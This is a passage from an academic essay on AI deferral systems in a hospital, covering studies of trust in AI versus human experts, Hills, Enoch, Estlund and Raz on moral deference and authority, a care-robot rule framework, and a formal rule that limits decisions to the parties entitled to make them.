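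Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each decision. Depending on the group, the expert either recommended an option or chose one that the participant could veto. Whether the expert recommended or chose had no significant effect on trust in the experts or on how often people followed them. The human's and the AI's suggestions were equally good by design. The table shows the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more trust or responsibility.

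| Rating | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Trust in capability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Responsibility for collateral damage (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |

Participants had more moral trust in the human, but this can't have been because the human gave better advice. Many thought that words such as "sincere" didn't apply to the AI at all. Their behaviour didn't match their moral trust. They departed from the two experts' suggestions about equally often at first, but on the last decision they rejected the human's 43% of the time and the AI's 38%. Colleagues who have worked together for years know more about each other than these participants knew about the experts, but the hospital still shouldn't treat high ratings or frequent agreement as evidence that someone is right.

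### Accepting a moral verdict on someone's word

Even if the hospital could identify the better judge, some philosophers think people should be reluctant to rely on her. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that adults have strong reasons not to settle moral questions by taking an expert's word, mainly because moral life requires understanding as well as true beliefs. Someone who understands why an action is right can explain it to others and apply the same reasons to a new case. If the officer warns the threatened person only because the ethicist said to, she may do the right thing but be unable to justify it to the patient.

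In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen contrasts this view with David Enoch's. Enoch argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so refusing to defer to someone who is more likely to reach a justified verdict takes a risk with other people's interests. In Case C, the officer has a 40% chance of being wrong and the ethicist 20%, so the officer would double the risk of wronging someone by deciding for herself. Hills has a partial answer, since she also accepts that there are probably situations in which a person should defer.

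Knutzen looks for a position between the two by separating how a person forms a moral belief from how she keeps it. A student may accept a professor's moral conclusion in class without following the argument. This seems acceptable if he thinks it through later, but disappointing if 20 years later he still believes it only because the professor said so. Believing an expert's claim about arctic foxes for 20 years on the same basis doesn't seem wrong in this way. Knutzen concludes that there is a standing presumption against moral deference, but that urgency or the burden of further reflection can outweigh it.

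This presumption is a weaker objection to deferral systems than it may seem. A deferral system transfers a decision, and the ethicist who receives it can decide for reasons she understands. The concern is about the colleagues who carry out her verdicts. It is easy to defend the officer's relying on her once, when an attack is threatened for that night. But if the system sends her every threat for ten years, the officer never has to think about one and comes to rely on her permanently.

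The hospital can reduce this problem by having the ethicist write down her reasons and discuss them with the officer afterward. The officer could also judge some of the less urgent conflicts herself. This would reduce accuracy somewhat at first, but it would give her practice and provide the missing evidence about how well she handles them.

### Why knowing better isn't enough

David Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) applies even to an expert whose record everyone accepts. Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones to make. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A person can be right about what someone else should do without having any authority over her. According to Estlund, authority needs a justification that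 is acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are.

Estlund was writing about governments and citizens, but hospitals face a similar problem. Suppose a visiting professor of ethics would be right on 95% of requests like Case C. A rule based only on accuracy would send her the patient's file. But the patient shared his diagnosis with the hospital in confidence and never agreed to let her see it. He could fairly complain that the decision wasn't hers to make, even if she decided correctly.

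In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment. On this view, the ethicist's better record could justify her authority over the officer. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Whether a relative may learn a patient's diagnosis could be such a matter, and if so, the patient should decide even if the ethicist would decide better.

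Expertise can still be a good reason to give someone authority. A hospital appoints an ethicist because it expects her to judge well, and patients can find out about the appointment and challenge it. Her authority comes from the appointment, so she keeps it even when another employee would be slightly more accurate.

Authority also brings responsibility. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' experiment, participants held the human expert more responsible than the AI, and gave the AI's programmer and seller intermediate ratings of 3.69 and 3.81. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that organisations can make people scapegoats for failures outside their control. If the rejector sends Case C without the original letter, or only an hour before the threatened attack, the ethicist may be blamed for a decision she had no chance to make well.

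Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by what the human can do. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only stop the process. In "endpoint action", the machine does some work, then the human answers one question, and that answer becomes the result. Deferral is a form of endpoint action, provided that the human can choose either answer. If the software lets the ethicist approve "withhold" or stop the request, but not choose "disclose", she is only monitoring it.

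### Resolving conflicts before they happen

People can also use their authority in advance by writing rules for expected conflicts. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, illustrate this with a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to leave her alone, but giving her the medicine could prevent harm. In their design, people make the moral choice by writing the rules that the robot later follows.

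Townsend and colleagues map the choice on a "decision ladder", a diagram that separates three levels of work. The robot reacts to simple signals, such as a medication timer, and applies known rules, such as checking whether a medicine is critical. Only people weigh the conflicting goals and predict the consequences. Doctors, carers and patients would decide which goal takes priority, and their decision becomes a rule with the form "when A then B unless C". The "unless" part, called a defeater, sets out an exception. Their example leads to four instructions for a user who refuses medicine:

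| Medicine | Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Urgent | Gives the medicine and calls for support within a minute |
| Critical | Less urgent | Does the same within two hours |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Doesn't give the medicine, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls for support and restarts the count |

A hospital could handle some conflicts between moral rules in the same way. Its confidentiality rule could become "withhold the diagnosis unless disclosure would warn an identified person of a threat, in which case contact the ethicist". Case C would then go to the ethicist however confident the classifier was. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that people have thought of every exception. Someone would still need to judge unexpected conflicts. The robot's rules are also only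 an illustration, because the researchers haven't yet collected the views of doctors, carers or patients.

The instructions for critical medicine show why it matters who writes the rules. Under them, the robot gives medicine to a patient who has refused it, without checking whether she is competent to refuse. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment. Doctors may know better than she does what her health requires, but that doesn't give them, or a robot following their rules, the right to overrule her. Townsend and colleagues ask the people who write the rules to imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy, including the patient's. This may make the rules fairer, but it doesn't replace her consent.

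### Choosing only among eligible people

The law, people's roles and the consent of those affected could determine who may decide a case, and the deferral rule could then choose among those people based on accuracy. No experimental evidence supports this proposal, but it requires only a small change to the deferral rule.

Let $E(x)$ be the set of parties entitled to decide case $x$. The model may belong to it and counts as party 0, with $q_0(x)=p(x)$ and no fee. The system gives the case to the party that achieves

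$$\min_{j\in E(x)}\big[1-q_j(x)+c_j(x)\big].$$

The ordinary rule for several people is the special case in which everyone, including the model, may decide everything.

The table applies this to Case C, with the original probabilities and the ethicist's earlier fee of 0.10.

| Who may decide Case C | Who receives it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model, officer and ethicist | Ethicist | 0.30 |
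| Officer and ethicist | Ethicist | 0.30 |
| Model and officer | Officer | 0.40 |
| Officer only | Officer | 0.40 |

If hospital policy lets only the officer decide on disclosures, following it adds 0.10 to the expected loss for each request like Case C. That may be a reason for the hospital to change the policy openly, for example by letting the ethicist decide too, but the system shouldn't bypass the policy by sending her the cases.

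The hospital can treat a moral rule, such as the confidentiality rule, as binding by removing the model from $E(x)$ whenever the classifier contradicts that rule. A person then decides every such conflict.

In Case B, the set may contain only the patient. The hospital can ask him whether his relative may know about the heritable condition. If his consent is what makes disclosure acceptable, his answer settles the matter, and deferral involves no choice. Asking for consent makes less sense in Case C if the patient is the one making the threat.

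The law may also give responsibility to someone who has never been an option in the hospital's system. In California, the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling gave psychotherapists a duty to protect an identifiable victim threatened by their patient. A hospital subject to such a rule would have to include the therapist among the people who can receive these cases, although its system may have no record of how well she judges them.

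A person may have the authority to give some answers but not others. Suppose the officer may refuse a disclosure but only the ethicist may approve one. In Case C, the officer can then only answer "withhold", which is right 45% of the time, so her expected error rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The system should use this error rate instead of her usual one. In general, $E(x)$ has to list which answers each party may give.

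In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) already limit their system to a set of experts that can change from case to case. But the set records who is available, not who has the authority to decide, and the system may always use its own prediction.

Whether an engineer can apply the restriction after training depends on the loss. With the cross-entropy loss for several people, the best scores are proportional to each option's chance of being right, so removing the ineligible options leaves the others in the correct order. The newer loss, which is 1 minus the total score of the right options, is lowest when a single option has the whole score. If that option is ineligible, all the others have a score of 0 and the system cannot rank them. With this loss, the engineer would need to exclude ineligible options during training too.

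### What the eligible set leaves open

The system still needs to estimate how accurate each eligible person is, so the credentials problem remains. But the restriction makes mistakes less serious, because a poor estimate can send a case only to someone entitled to decide it. If the hospital can't estimate accuracy, it can choose an eligible person who is available soonest or has no personal stake in the case, or it can have the eligible people take turns.

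The system also has to infer from the recorded features who is eligible to decide each case, and it can get this wrong. If it misclassifies 10 of 100 threats as ordinary requests, the model may decide those 10 without permission. System accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because an unauthorised decision can still be correct. The hospital would have to check separately how often a person or model without authority decided a case.

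Sometimes nobody who is allowed to decide a case will be available. If only the ethicist may decide Case C and the hospital can't reach her before a threatened attack, the system needs a fallback. The hospital has to choose one in advance and decide who has the authority to approve it.

Defining $E(x)$ is the most difficult task. A law may permit a warning that the patient has forbidden, while hospital policy gives the decision to a third person. Someone must decide which takes priority. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, face a similar problem with moral theories. They leave the choice of theories to the people who must approve a system before its use, such as owners, regulators or those it affects, and they expect the approved theories to conflict. A hospital that writes its own list could leave out anyone who tends to disclose, just as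 the designer of a simulated jury can choose jurors to get a particular verdict. Publishing the list would let patients and staff object, but they would still need someone with the authority to hear the objection.
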